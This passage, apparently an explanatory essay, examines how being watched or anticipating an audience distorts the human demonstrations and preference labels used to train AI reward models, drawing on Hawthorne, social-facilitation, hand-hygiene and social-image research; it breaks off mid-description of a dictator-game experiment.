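# Observer and Audience Effects on Human Demonstrations and Preference Labels

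## How human behaviour is turned into a reward function

Developers train many AI systems on human behaviour. In some cases, a person called a demonstrator carries out a task while a machine records it, and the system learns from the recording. In others, a person called an annotator reads two outputs and says which is better, and the system learns to produce more of the kind annotators prefer. The record of one such comparison is a preference label.

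People behave differently when someone is watching, when they have guessed what a researcher hopes to find, and when they know what their answers are for. Psychologists and economists have studied these observer and audience effects for decades. The effects matter to machine learning because its algorithms treat a recorded choice as evidence of what a person wants, but a choice made in front of an audience may also reflect what the person wants the audience to think.

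### Inferring rewards from actions

A reward function is a rule that gives each action or output a number for how good it is. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers such a rule from behaviour, assuming that the behaviour roughly maximises the reward. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) traces the idea to Kalman's 1964 work on recovering an objective from optimal behaviour, which Ng and Russell brought into AI in 2000.

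People do not act optimally, so the algorithm needs a model of how they fall short. The usual one is the Boltzmann choice rule:

P(a) ∝ exp(Q(a)/λ)

Here P(a) is the probability that the person takes action a, and Q(a) is the value of that action to her, including immediate and later rewards. The parameter λ sets how random her choices are. When λ is close to zero, she nearly always takes the best action, and as λ grows, her choices get closer to picking every action with equal probability. Many papers, including *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), instead multiply Q by a parameter β, which equals 1/λ.

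Suppose a woman either washes up after dinner or leaves the dishes until morning. Overall, washing up is worth 3 to her and leaving the dishes is worth 2. With λ = 1, the chance that she washes up is exp(3)/(exp(3) + exp(2)), or about 73%. With λ = 0.5, it is about 88%.

IRL runs this calculation in reverse. The algorithm has a record in which she washed up on 73 evenings out of 100. The gap in value between the two actions is then λ × ln(73/27), or about 1 if λ is 1. The algorithm can recover only this gap, because adding 10 to both values would not change the probabilities. The gap also depends on the λ the analyst assumes, so with λ = 0.5 the same record implies a gap of about 0.5. According to *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, it is worse to overestimate how consistent people are (by setting λ too low) than to underestimate it. In realistic problems,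 with many situations and actions, the algorithm searches for a reward function that makes the whole record of behaviour probable.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives the Boltzmann rule by assuming that a person settles for somewhat less than the best available reward. Of all the distributions of choices that fit this assumption, the Boltzmann distribution is the one that assumes nothing further about her. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) grants that the rule is useful but argues for richer models, on the grounds that people act for reasons that a value and a degree of randomness do not capture.

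### From comparisons to a reward model

It is hard to write an ideal answer to a difficult question and much easier to say which of two answers is better. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook, gives this as one of the main reasons why developers collect comparisons at all. To turn comparisons into numbers they use a rule that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

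P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r is the reward of each output. If reply A has a reward of 2 and reply B a reward of 0.5, the difference is 1.5, and the Bradley–Terry rule predicts that an annotator will prefer A about 82% of the time. Conversely, 82 votes out of 100 for A imply a difference of ln(82/18), or about 1.5. The Bradley–Terry rule is the Boltzmann rule with two options and λ fixed at 1, so any flaw in one as a model of human choice is likely to apply to the other.

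Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies the rule to language models. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks the process into four steps. First, annotators rank possible outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness. Where several people have judged the same output, the developers then combine their judgements, for instance by majority vote. Next, they fit a reward model, a reward function estimated from the preference labels that can score any output, including those no human has read. Finally, they adjust the language model by reinforcement learning until it tends to produce outputs that score well. Newer methods, of which Direct Preference Optimization is the best known, skip the last two steps and train the language model directly on the labelled pairs.

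The reward model amplifies small biases in annotators' comparisons. It generalises from a limited number of comparisons to an unlimited number of replies, so any habit that annotators share will also affect the scores of replies they never compared.

### Who supplies the data, and who can see it

An annotator or demonstrator usually has some idea of who will see her choices. Her observation condition is this belief, together with what she thinks those people will do with the choices. The three main ways of gathering data in 2026 create quite different conditions.

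Companies that want preference labels mostly buy them. In a typical contract, according to Lambert, the buyer and a data vendor agree on instructions, which are often intricate and full of corner cases, and the vendor then delivers labels in weekly batches over about six weeks. A contract of roughly $500,000 is considered small. In an early interface from the AI company Anthropic, annotators chatted with a model and marked on an eight-point scale which of two replies they preferred. The developers later reduced each mark to "better" or "worse".

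Developers instruct these annotators in advance how to interpret good behaviour (D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth, 2026, *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*), so the labels do not simply reflect the annotators' tastes. Coyne adds that developers are often unclear about what they are asking for. An annotator may be there to reproduce the designers' view, to give evidence about some fact or about what the community thinks, or to decide on the public's behalf. A developer who checks an annotator's labels against "gold" answers written in-house has in effect asked for the designers' view, even if the question on the screen was which reply the annotator prefers.

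Someone generally checks the work of the people who produce training data for AI. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is to teach AI to replace them"; 科技迷M, 2026) follows Katya, the pseudonym of a writer who worked for the data company Mercor. She had to install monitoring software, further reviewers checked her work, and managers called the model's owner only "the client". Mercor hired more than 30,000 contractors in 2025, and a spokeswoman told Mint (*Job seekers find a new source of income*) that time-tracking software is partly meant to stop them from using AI to do the critiques.

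The privacy group noyb and the data company Scale AI disagree about how closely workers are watched on Outlier, a Scale AI platform with more than 900,000 freelancers. In October 2026, noyb alleged that up to 19 trackers follow workers and that keystrokes and mouse movements are recorded every few seconds, according to Reuters' *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance*. Scale AI called the claims unfounded. It said in Reuters' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers* that workers consent to its practices and themselves switch on a separate tool that records screen activity on certain projects. Both sides therefore accept that some annotators work under screen capture. Outlier's August 2026 terms provide for a screenshot about once a minute on selected projects, according to Centrum.cz's *Trénují umělou inteligenci, ale někdo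 sleduje i je*.

Ordinary users supply labels too, usually without pay and while doing something else. ChatGPT sometimes shows users two replies and asks which they prefer. Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, presume that such choices train a later reward model, though Lambert notes that some applications use them only to compare models. On the public website Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, visitors make the same kind of judgement and can declare a tie. Votes on a public forum can also serve as labels. *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) as consisting of Reddit posts with pairs of human-written responses and the community's votes on them.

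Robots need demonstrations of physical work. One way to collect them is to have people steer the robot. The Los Angeles Times' *Why hundreds of people in L.A. are strapping cameras on their bodies* (2026) reports that China has more than 40 state-owned centres where people do this in virtual reality headsets. It is cheaper to film people doing the work themselves, without a robot. Yang (2026), in *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future*, reports that the company Micro1 receives more than 160,000 hours of household video a month from about 4,000 people in 71 countries. Much of this material goes to systems that copy human movements without estimating a reward function, but these systems also treat the recorded action as a sample of how the person acts.

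Being filmed changes how people work. The Los Angeles Times followed a worker who narrated his cleaning because a manager had told him to. A couple in Pasadena lost payment for one recording after reviewers found that steam had blocked the picture. They have avoided cooking steamy dishes since, so an algorithm that inferred their taste in food from later footage would get it wrong. Another company in the article, Sunain, instructs its contributors to behave naturally and to interrupt one task for another as they normally would.

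| Who makes the choice | Platform or vendor | Reviewer | Employer or client | Researchers | Public | Future model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid annotator | Yes, on some projects with screen capture | Usually | The client receives the labels and may stay anonymous | The client's own, and others if it releases the data | Only after a release | Trains on the labels |
| User choosing between two replies | Yes | Unclear | None on a personal account | The company's own, and others if it releases the data, as Arena has | Only after a release | Probably trains on the choice |
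| Voter on a public forum | Yes | None needed | None | Vote totals | Vote totals | Trains on the totals |
| Person steering a robot | The training centre | Unclear | Yes, where the centre employs her | The robot's developers | Normally no | Trains on the movements |
| Person wearing a camera | Yes, including her voice if she narrates | Yes | Yes, in a factory | Those who buy the footage | Normally no, though family or colleagues may be in the room | Trains on the video |

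The table shows who can see a person's choice, but an observation condition depends on who the person believes can see it, and that belief can be wrong. NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) describes Shoba Kirubakaran, who packs aprons in an Indian textile factory and had worn a camera at work three times. She learned from the reporter that the footage was meant for training robots. Until then, she knew she was being filmed but could not have been performing for a robot. A chatbot user may make the opposite error and imagine a human reader where there is none. Little is public about which employees of an AI company can see an individual user's choices.

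### How much of this data is public

Nobody seems to have counted all the public human preference data, but a few well-known datasets indicate its scale. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) lists the parts of one open training mix of some 796,000 examples. About 273,000 of these rest on human judgement: 115,396 from the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF, a set of conversations that Anthropic's annotators judged, 93,301 from SHP, 37,131 from HelpSteer and 26,874 from PKU-SafeRLHF. GPT-4, a language model, judged most of the rest.

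Other sets are smaller and better documented. The public Chatbot Arena set used in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) has 32,980 comparisons after duplicates are removed. For PRISM, 1,500 people in 75 countries talked to 21 models, and the set includes their demographic details, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which shares its title with Lambert's book. MultiPref, used in *ResponseRank* (2025), has four labels on every item, two from experts and two from crowdworkers, drawn from a pool of 227 annotators.

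All this is probably a small part of what companies hold. Lambert says that as of 2026 no open model has come with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The methods matter as much as the labels here, because without them an outsider cannot reconstruct what annotators believed about their audience.

### The assumption, and the private preference

Neither formula has a term for the observer. In the Boltzmann rule the value Q belongs to the action, and in the Bradley–Terry rule the reward r belongs to the output. Both therefore assume that the choice depends on the options and not on the observation condition. For any two observation conditions o and o′:

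P(a | options, o) = P(a | options, o′)

Under this assumption, if the woman with the dishes washes up on 73% of evenings when she is alone, she should also wash up on 73% of evenings when her mother-in-law is staying. The assumption still holds if the guest makes both options more pleasant by the same amount, because only the difference between them affects her choices. It fails if the guest makes one option more attractive relative to the other, or changes how consistently the woman chooses, which amounts to a change in λ.

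More data does not correct a failure of this kind. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) makes the general point that if the choice rule cannot explain what people do even when their reward is known, nobody can recover the correct reward from their behaviour alone. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) write that standard RLHF assumes that each annotator has a preference about the reply, that the task captures it, and that combining the answers of people who disagree recovers the truth. An observer can undermine the second assumption, since an annotator can have a definite preference and still record a different one.

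To say that a label departs from a preference, one must specify which preference. A private preference is what a person would choose from a given set of options if she believed that nobody else, including the reviewer, the company, friends and strangers, would ever learn of it. She does not need a ranking in her head beforehand. People often make up their minds on the spot when a question is unfamiliar, and there is still a fact about what she would have picked unobserved. The preference need not be stable either. Even consistent answers may differ from it, for example when an annotator gives the same answer every week with the same reviewer in mind.

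A person's private preference is easy to confuse with her stated preference, her considered preference and her welfare. Suppose an entrepreneur asks a chatbot about her business plan and gets two replies, one that praises the plan and one that finds a serious error in it. Her private preference is the reply she would pick when alone, which is the praise. Her stated preference is what she tells a colleague she likes, which is frank criticism. Her considered preference is what she would choose if she thought it over with full information, which might be the criticism. Her welfare is what is actually good for her, and that could be either reply, since the criticism may protect her savings or discourage her from a venture that would have worked. A dataset might match any one of these without matching the others.

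The assumption can fail in four ways. Being watched may change what a person does even if she doesn't know what the watcher wants to see. She may choose the option that makes her look better to the people who will learn of her choice. She may guess what the data collector wants and supply it. And if she knows that a machine will learn from her choice, she may try to teach it by showing how the task is done instead of simply doing it.

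## What changes when people know they are being watched

Reactivity is a change in a person's behaviour caused by her awareness that someone is observing or studying her. In the simplest case, the observer has no known wishes and no power to reward or punish. For example, a woman at her desk might work differently while a stranger mends a lamp in the corner of the office with his back to her, even though she has no reason to think he cares how she works. His presence alone would then be enough to change her behaviour.

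Outside a laboratory, people who watch someone work usually want something, and the worker usually has some idea what it is. Much of the evidence on reactivity therefore also reflects attempts to please or impress the observer. Experiments that come close to isolating the effect of observation itself mostly find that it is small. The largest effects come from settings where people know exactly what the observer is checking.

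### The Hawthorne effect and its size

Reactivity is often called the Hawthorne effect, after a Western Electric factory near Chicago. Between 1924 and 1927, engineers there varied the lighting in rooms where women assembled relays and wound coils, to test whether better light raised output. In the famous version of the story, output rose after every change, even when the engineers dimmed the lights, so the women must have been responding to the attention.

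For decades, researchers believed that the data from the Hawthorne lighting experiments no longer existed. Levitt and List (2009), in *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*, found the data in two archives and saw no sign that changing the lighting raised output. The engineers had made all their lighting changes on Mondays. Output rose on those Mondays, but it rose just as much on Mondays when the lighting stayed the same, because the workers produced very little on Saturdays.

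Output also rose and fell similarly in rooms with and without experiments. In the second round, the engineers changed the lighting in only one of three rooms. Output in that room peaked about 20% above its original level, but it also rose substantially in the other two, and it fell in all three the following summer.

Levitt and List did find weak signs of reactivity. Output was 3–4% higher during the experiments than before them, after adjusting for the weather, the amount of light and long-run trends. This difference disappeared in a stricter analysis that compared only days in the same room and month. Output also responded slightly more to changes in artificial light, which the engineers announced, than to changes in daylight. Izawa (2011) objects that Levitt and List glossed over critical details of the experiments, which is a reason to be cautious about even these small estimates.

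Later experiments at the factory varied rest breaks and working hours, but they are poor evidence about observation because the way the women were managed also changed. *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* (McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne, 2014) excluded them for this reason and found 19 studies designed to measure the effect, nearly all in health research. These studies had people answer questions about their own behaviour, observed them directly, or made them aware that they were part of a study. Twelve found a statistically significant effect.

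The reviewers combined the studies with yes-or-no outcomes into an odds ratio, which compares the odds of an action under two conditions. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The overall ratio was 1.17 (95% confidence interval 1.06 to 1.30). If half of a group would normally take a screening test, a ratio of 1.17 would mean that 54% did so. The ratio was 1.21, equivalent to 55%, in the eight studies of people who were under observation or knew about the research. It was only 1.06 in the five randomised trials, which are better at ruling out other explanations, and the interval included 1.

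In *Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care*, Berkhout, Berbra and colleagues (2022) set out to explain an unexpected result from their own trial of flu-vaccination posters in French waiting rooms. Vaccination had risen by about 3% in surgeries with and without posters, while it fell in the surrounding district. They pooled 15 later studies and found an odds ratio of 1.41 for the Hawthorne effect, which would raise a 50% rate to 59%. But the result depended heavily on study quality. The eight stronger studies gave 1.04, which was not statistically significant, and the seven weaker ones gave 1.79.

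Selection can easily look like reactivity in a weak study. People who agree to take part in research often differ from those who decline, for example because they are more interested in the outcome, and they might behave differently even if nobody were watching. Berkhout and colleagues include this kind of selection in their definition of the Hawthorne effect, but for someone who wants to know how observation changes a given person's behaviour, it is a reason to trust the lower figure.

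McCambridge and colleagues doubt that there is a single effect to measure, since so much depends on the task and the setting. In a companion paper, *Research participation effects*, McCambridge, Kypri and Elbourne (2014) prefer the term in the title because taking part in research can change people in several ways. For example, asking a bicycle owner how often she rides may prompt her to ride more, whatever she thinks the researcher wants. An average over such different cases, most of them from clinics, cannot be used to correct an annotator's labels.

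### Easy tasks and hard tasks

A small average effect may also result from opposite effects that partly cancel out. In 1965 the psychologist Robert Zajonc proposed that the presence of other people makes a person more alert, which strengthens her dominant response, the one that habit makes most likely. Under this theory, known as social facilitation, an audience improves performance on easy or well-practised tasks, where the dominant response is usually right, and worsens it on hard or unfamiliar tasks, where that response is often wrong.

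*Social Facilitation of Dominant Responses by the Presence of an Audience* (Cottrell, Sekerak and colleagues, 1968) tested whether the mere presence of other people is enough to change behaviour. Forty-five students learned ten nonsense words, practising some far more than others. They then had to say which word was in each flash on a screen, but most flashes were too short and dim to read, so the students were mostly guessing. They guessed the heavily practised words more often when two other students watched attentively. When the two others wore blindfolds, supposedly to prepare for a different experiment, the guesses did not differ reliably from those of students who sat alone. The researchers concluded that the effect requires spectators, not just company.

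Markus (1978), in *The Effect of Mere Presence on Social Facilitation*, pointed out that people who sit alone in these experiments still know that the experimenter is recording their performance. In the word experiment, for instance, an intercom connected the student to the experimenter in the next room. The "alone" condition therefore already included an observer, which might have hidden the effect of adding two more people to the room.

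Markus timed people who thought nobody was interested in their performance. She told 45 male students that they would take part in a group experiment and had to look alike. Each man took off his shoes and put on large socks, size 12 tennis shoes and a lab coat that tied at the back. Later he heard that the experiment had been cancelled and changed back into his own shoes. An assistant secretly timed him through a one-way mirror.

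Male students took about 16.5 seconds per step to deal with their own shoes when alone, 13.5 seconds when another man sat in the corner repairing equipment with his back turned, and 11.7 seconds when the other man watched. With unfamiliar clothes, they were slower in company, taking 28.9 seconds alone, 32.7 seconds when the man's back was turned, and 33.9 seconds when he watched. The man with his back turned could not judge how they dressed, so this is good evidence that another person's presence alone can affect performance, although there were only 15 students in each condition.

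*Social facilitation* (Bond and Titus, 1983) combined 241 studies with nearly 24,000 participants. In the typical experiment, the presence of others explained between 0.3% and 3% of the variation in performance. For two groups of equal size, that is a difference of roughly a tenth to a third of a standard deviation. People were faster at simple tasks when others were present, and slower and less accurate at complex ones, as Zajonc's theory predicts. They were also slightly more accurate at simple tasks, but this gain might disappear if unpublished null results were included.

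Later evidence is broadly consistent with this for people, but less so with Zajonc's explanation. Van Meurs, Greve and Strauss reviewed 82 studies of movement and found that having others present generally helped with tasks that depend on physical condition, but results differed for tasks that need coordination under time and precision pressure. Zajonc believed the mechanism was basic enough to apply to cockroaches, but in a 2020 replication described in FORRT's *Social Facilitation*, cockroaches were slower in company on both simple and complex tasks.

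If the findings on guessing carry over to annotation, they matter most when an annotator sees little difference between two replies. She may then choose out of habit, such as by picking the longer one, and she might do so more often when someone is watching, even if the observer has no opinion about length.

### Hand cleaning with and without an auditor

To measure reactivity in everyday work, a researcher needs a record of what people do when nobody is watching. The linguist William Labov called the difficulty of getting such a record the observer's paradox. Linguists want to know how people talk when they aren't being systematically observed, but can only find out by systematically observing them, and people tend to speak more formally when they know a linguist is recording them. One way around the paradox is to use a record that people barely notice.

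*Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring* (Srigley et al., 2014) used an electronic system to log every use of soap and alcohol rub in two hospital units for eight months. The system also tracked the auditors who came to check whether staff cleaned their hands. Staff used each dispenser 3.75 times an hour when an auditor could see it, compared with 1.48 times for dispensers that were out of sight at the same moment. The rate was 1.50 in the few minutes before an auditor arrived, so the increase was probably not due to auditors happening to come at busy times. Inside patients' rooms, there was no significant change.

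Other hospitals have reported similar gaps. In *Out of sight, out of mind*, Vaisman, Bannerman and colleagues logged about 2.5 times as many hand-cleaning events in the room closest to an auditor on two Toronto transplant wards. *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* reports that staff in a São Paulo intensive care unit cleaned their hands on 65–71% of required occasions when a human observer was present and on 40% when none was. The 40% comes from round-the-clock monitoring, so part of the gap may reflect differences between day and night.

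In *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations*, Rahe, Exner and Kruse (2026) observed staff in a German intensive care unit and compared the dispenser logs with those from mornings without an observer. The observed adherence rate was 70%, and they estimate that the true rate was about 53%. Their counts suggest an even lower rate of about 47%, because staff cleaned their hands a third less often without an observer (2.6 times per patient per hour, compared with 3.9).

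Even a change from 53% to 70% is an odds ratio of about 2.1, far above the averages in the systematic reviews. The likely reason is that everyone on the ward knows what the auditor wants to see and can do it in a few seconds. In *Updates and future directions regarding hand hygiene in the healthcare setting*, a hand-hygiene task force lists ease of compliance, low initial compliance and frequent opportunities for observation among the factors that influence the effect.

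The observer's identity seems to matter too. The observer in the German study was a trained student. When a well-known hygiene specialist had observed the same unit over the years, the rate had been 80–85%. An annotator whose labels are checked against a company's own answers is in much the same position as these nurses, since she also knows there is a standard and someone is checking.

### Pictures of eyes

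If people reacted automatically to being watched, they might respond even to a picture of an observer. *No evidence that a range of artificial monitoring cues influence online donations* describes an early study in which Bateson and colleagues put pictures above an honesty box in a university tea room. People paid more for their drinks when the picture showed eyes than when it showed flowers. Other researchers used the dictator game, in which one player decides how much money to give to another, and reported that players gave more when they could see an image of eyes.

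Later meta-analyses of such experiments found little or no effect on generosity. *No effect of 'watching eyes'* describes a failed replication with 355 people, which had a 95% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in an earlier study. Neither the eyes nor a real audience made people give more, even though people with a real audience felt more observed. *No evidence that a range of artificial monitoring cues influence online donations* also found no effect among workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, where working conditions resemble those of many annotators.

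There is better evidence that pictures of eyes discourage bad behaviour. *Watching eyes do not stop dogs stealing food* cites a meta-analysis that found a robust reduction in antisocial acts. Laboratory studies also continue to find positive effects on generosity, including *Imagined eye cue increased altruistic behavior toward charity instead of stranger*. Still, a cartoon face on the screen is unlikely to make an annotator change many labels. She is more likely to change them because she believes that a person will look at them.

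### More effort or a different preference

A person may behave differently when watched because she tries harder or performs better, or because she prefers a different result. Suppose a cook chops vegetables more evenly while a camera is on. If she always aims for even pieces, the recording is a better guide to her aims than an ordinary evening, but it is a worse guide if she likes a rough stew and is only being neat for the camera.

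An observer may change what a person wants or how well she pursues it, but a demonstration shows only the combined effect. Suppose a woman washes the dishes on 73% of evenings when she is alone and on 88% when her mother-in-law is staying. Under the Boltzmann rule, the gap in value between her two options may have doubled, or her choices may have become less random, with λ falling from 1 to 0.5. Both explanations predict 88%, so observing more evenings with the guest would not distinguish them.

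Much of the hand-cleaning evidence can fairly be described as a choice about effort. Careful work takes time, and a nurse who cleans her hands more often near an auditor evidently finds it more worthwhile there. Rahe and colleagues point out that staff knew exactly how to comply and did so when someone was watching. But this explanation does not fit Markus's students, who took longer over the unfamiliar clothes when another man was in the room, even though they had nothing to gain by being slower.

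In the German unit, staff cleaned their hands more often when observed but used about the same amount of disinfectant each time (2.9 millilitres compared with 2.8). Observation seems to have affected the decision to clean more than the routine that followed. This is only one hospital, but it suggests that decisions and routines are worth checking separately in any recording.

Suppose a hospital films a surgeon's operations to train a surgical robot. She has stitched thousands of wounds, so social facilitation predicts that she will stitch slightly faster on film. It also predicts that she will be slower or clumsier than usual if she meets an unusual bleed. Neither change is evidence of what she is trying to achieve. But she might also choose a longer, more cautious operation because it would be easier to defend to colleagues who see the film. A robot trained on the film would then learn that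 she considers the cautious operation better. Bare reactivity cannot explain that choice, which depends on an audience whose opinion she cares about.

Suppose a driver usually goes 35 miles per hour where the limit is 30, but keeps to 30 in a car fitted with cameras and speed sensors. She could always have driven at 30, so her choice of speed has changed rather than her skill, presumably because she knows the limit and imagines that someone will check. If instead she brakes more smoothly on her usual route and parks badly in an unfamiliar garage, bare reactivity is a plausible explanation. An algorithm that inferred her preferences directly from all this behavior would underestimate how much she values getting home early and might infer that she doesn't mind parking badly.

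For an annotator, effort mostly means reading carefully. Someone who expects a review may read both replies to the end, which may bring her labels closer to her private preference than if nobody checked. But she may also choose the reply she thinks the reviewer would choose, which moves her labels further from that preference. Either effect could explain a rise in agreement between annotators under review.

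### Whether people get used to it

Habituation is the fading of a reaction to something that continues or is repeated. If people got used to a camera within an hour, developers could discard the first hour of footage. However, much of the evidence concerns what happens after an observer leaves. On the Toronto wards, the effect did not last beyond the first hour after the auditor left. In the German unit, hand cleaning immediately dropped back to its earlier level. The change in behaviour therefore depends on the observer being there, but these results do not establish whether people get used to an observer who stays.

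The effect may grow at the start of a visit. *Effect of Frequency of Changing Point-of-Use Reminder Signs* describes a hospital trial that used observers with a cover story and limited each visit to 15 minutes, because earlier work had found that hand cleaning tends to increase after about that long. Staff probably need time to notice an observer or work out why she is there, so the first few minutes of a recording made by an unannounced observer might be the most natural.

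Some evidence suggests that people get used to permanent recording. The German unit had logged every use of its dispensers for at least six months before the study began, yet staff still missed about half of the occasions to clean their hands when no human observer was present. The log clearly did not have the effect of a permanent auditor. It is impossible to say whether staff had stopped thinking about it or had never minded, particularly as the data did not identify individuals.

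In a review of educational research, Clark and Sugrue estimated that novelty raised scores by an average of 0.5 standard deviations for up to four weeks, 0.3 in weeks five to eight, and 0.2 after that. These estimates are for novelty in general, not for observers, but they suggest that habituation might take weeks. McCambridge and colleagues found only two studies with effects that lasted beyond six months. Both relied on self-reports and assessed participants repeatedly, which kept reminding them of the study.

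People are most likely to get used to being recorded when the recording has no consequences for them. The couple in Pasadena gave up steamy dishes after a rule about clear pictures cost them payment for a recording. They may forget about the camera, but they have no reason to cook those dishes again as long as the rule affects their pay.

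## Choosing with an audience in mind

A person manages her image when she chooses an option partly because of what other people will conclude about her. The image term is the part of the option's value to her that comes from those conclusions. Suppose an annotator compares two jokes and finds the crude one funnier, but marks the clean one as better because her supervisor reads her labels. Nobody has told her which joke to prefer, but she does not want her supervisor to know that she liked the crude one.

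A stranger mending a lamp can change how someone works even if he has no interest in her. The image term, by contrast, depends on what she thinks the audience will infer and how much she cares about their opinion. It can affect her choices without any lying. A woman who gives more to charity because her neighbours will hear about it has still given the money, but an algorithm that used the gift to measure her generosity would overestimate how generous she is.

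### The image term in a formula

Bénabou and Tirole (2006), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, model a person who decides how much to contribute to something that benefits others. In slightly simplified notation, she chooses the contribution a that maximises

(v + m·y)·a − C(a) + x·[g·E(v | a, y) − h·E(m | a, y)]

The first part is what she gets from contributing, no matter who is watching. In it, v is how much she values helping, y is the payment for each unit she contributes, and m is how much she values money. C(a) measures the time and effort that contributing takes.

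The rest is the image term. Other people can't see v or m, so they estimate both from what she does and what she earns from it. E(v | a, y) is their estimate of how public-spirited she is, and E(m | a, y) is their estimate of how greedy she is. The weights g and h measure how much she cares about each estimate. Visibility, x, covers how likely people are to find out, how many of them will, and how long they will remember.

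Suppose a village asks its residents to spend a Saturday morning clearing the park, without pay. The value they place on helping is spread evenly from 0 to 10, and each of them values keeping the morning free at 6.5. If nobody could see who came, only the 35% who value helping at more than 6.5 would turn up.

Now suppose everyone can see who comes. Half the village turns up, those who value helping at 5 or more. Their average value is 7.5, compared with 2.5 for those who stay at home, so turning up raises the neighbours' estimate of a resident by 5. If she gives that estimate a weight of 0.3 (x times g), being seen is worth 1.5 to her. A resident who values helping at 6 would stay at home if nobody were looking, because 6 is less than 6.5, but she comes when others can see her, because 6 + 1.5 is more than 6.5. Her neighbours' estimates are right on average, since people who turn up do value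 helping more than people who don't. But anyone who took attendance as a sign that a resident values helping at more than 6.5 would be wrong about this resident.

In the Boltzmann rule, the same image term adds to the value Q of each action. If the woman with the dishes chooses equally consistently whether or not her mother-in-law is in the house, the image term adds about 1 to the difference in value between washing the dishes and leaving them.

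### When everybody does it

The audience's conclusions depend on what other people do. In the village, the average resident values helping at 5. The honour of turning up is how far the average for those who turn up is above 5, and the stigma of staying at home is how far the average for those who stay at home is below 5.

| Share who turn up | Average value of those who come | Average value of those who stay at home | Honour | Stigma |
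|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 7.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 5.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

When nearly everybody attends, neighbours learn almost nothing about a resident who does, but staying at home becomes embarrassing. The total pressure to attend is the sum of honour and stigma, and it is 5 in every row only because values are evenly spread.

In other populations, the total changes as more people take part. If there are only a few very selfish people, the pressure grows, because most residents are keen not to be mistaken for them. In one of Bénabou and Tirole's examples, it is twice as strong when almost everyone contributes as when almost no one does. If there are only a few saints, the pressure shrinks, because the honour fades faster than the stigma grows. Bénabou and Tirole expect crime to follow the first pattern, since nobody admires a person for having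 no criminal record, and heroism to follow the second.

When the pressure grows quickly enough, the same population can settle into more than one norm. Everyone might contribute because abstaining would be shameful, or nobody might contribute because abstaining is normal. An outsider who saw only how people in two villages behaved might conclude that they had very different values, even if their values were alike.

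If almost all annotators mark a polite reply as better than an insulting one, an annotator gains no credit for doing the same, but she may worry about being the exception. The labels could therefore be unanimous even if a minority privately preferred the insulting reply.

### When the act is paid

Payment makes a good deed harder to interpret. If the village paid people to clear the park, some would come for the money, and neighbours couldn't tell them from the residents who cared about the park. Everyone who came would therefore look greedier and less public-spirited. Psychologists call this the overjustification effect.

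Bénabou and Tirole calculate how much credit is lost when values follow a normal distribution and people who value helping more are no more or less likely to value money. If someone contributes more than the audience expected, the share of the surprise that they put down to public spirit is

ρ(y) = 1/(1 + y²·s²)

where s is how much people differ in their love of money, divided by how much they differ in their wish to help. If s is 1, observers credit all of the surprise to public spirit when there is no payment, half when y is 1, and a fifth when y is 2. A payment therefore attracts people who want the money and puts off people who wanted the credit. If enough people care about the credit, total contributions fall.

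Bénabou and Tirole cite an experiment in which Mellström and Johannesson asked 238 people to join a blood-donor programme. Without payment, 52% of women and 28% of men agreed. With a payment of about $7, 30% of women and 37% of men agreed, though the change for men was not statistically significant. When people could give the money to a cancer charity, 53% of women and 33% of men agreed.

The model predicts the recovery among women, because giving the money away removes the suspicion that they came for it. But the explanation for the difference between women and men assumes that women care more about being seen as caring, which the experiment did not measure. The groups were also small, with about 40 people each if they were equal in size.

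Publicity can weaken its own effect in the same way. If some people care much more about their image than others, an audience that sees a very public good deed will suspect that the person did it for show. In the model, once visibility is high, making an act eight times as visible only doubles the average image incentive. An AI company that published its annotators' names beside their labels might therefore see the labels change less than it expected.

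There is also some field evidence that people do good deeds to be seen. When Switzerland introduced postal voting, it became easier to vote but harder for neighbours to notice who had voted. Funk, whom Bénabou and Tirole cite, found that overall turnout did not rise and that it fell in small communes.

### Hiding behind chance

In dictator games, one player, the dictator, decides how to divide money with another, and typically 20–30% of dictators give away exactly half. A sense of fairness alone doesn't easily explain why so many choose an even split, because even a fair-minded person would usually be a little happier keeping slightly more.

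Andreoni and Bernheim (2009), in *Social Image and the 50–50 Norm*, suggest that people also want others to see them as fair. In a dictator game, someone who gives away $9 of $20 keeps only a dollar more than she would with an equal split, but she reveals that she cares less about fairness than the people who gave $10. Few people find that worthwhile, so most either give half or keep considerably more.

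To test the idea, they varied how confidently an audience could blame the dictator for an unequal split. They put students at the University of Wisconsin–Madison into 59 pairs, each with $20 to divide. Partners stood and greeted each other, and at the end the experimenter wrote every pair's result on a board for the whole room to see.

In some rounds, a random outcome could replace the dictator's decision. Everyone knew the probability of this, which was 0%, 25%, 50% or 75%, but only the dictator knew whether it had happened. The random outcome gave the partner either $1 or $19 in one group of pairs, and either nothing or all $20 in the other. The researchers recorded what dictators chose in rounds where their own decisions counted. Their options were the same at every probability, and only what the others in the room could infer from the result varied.

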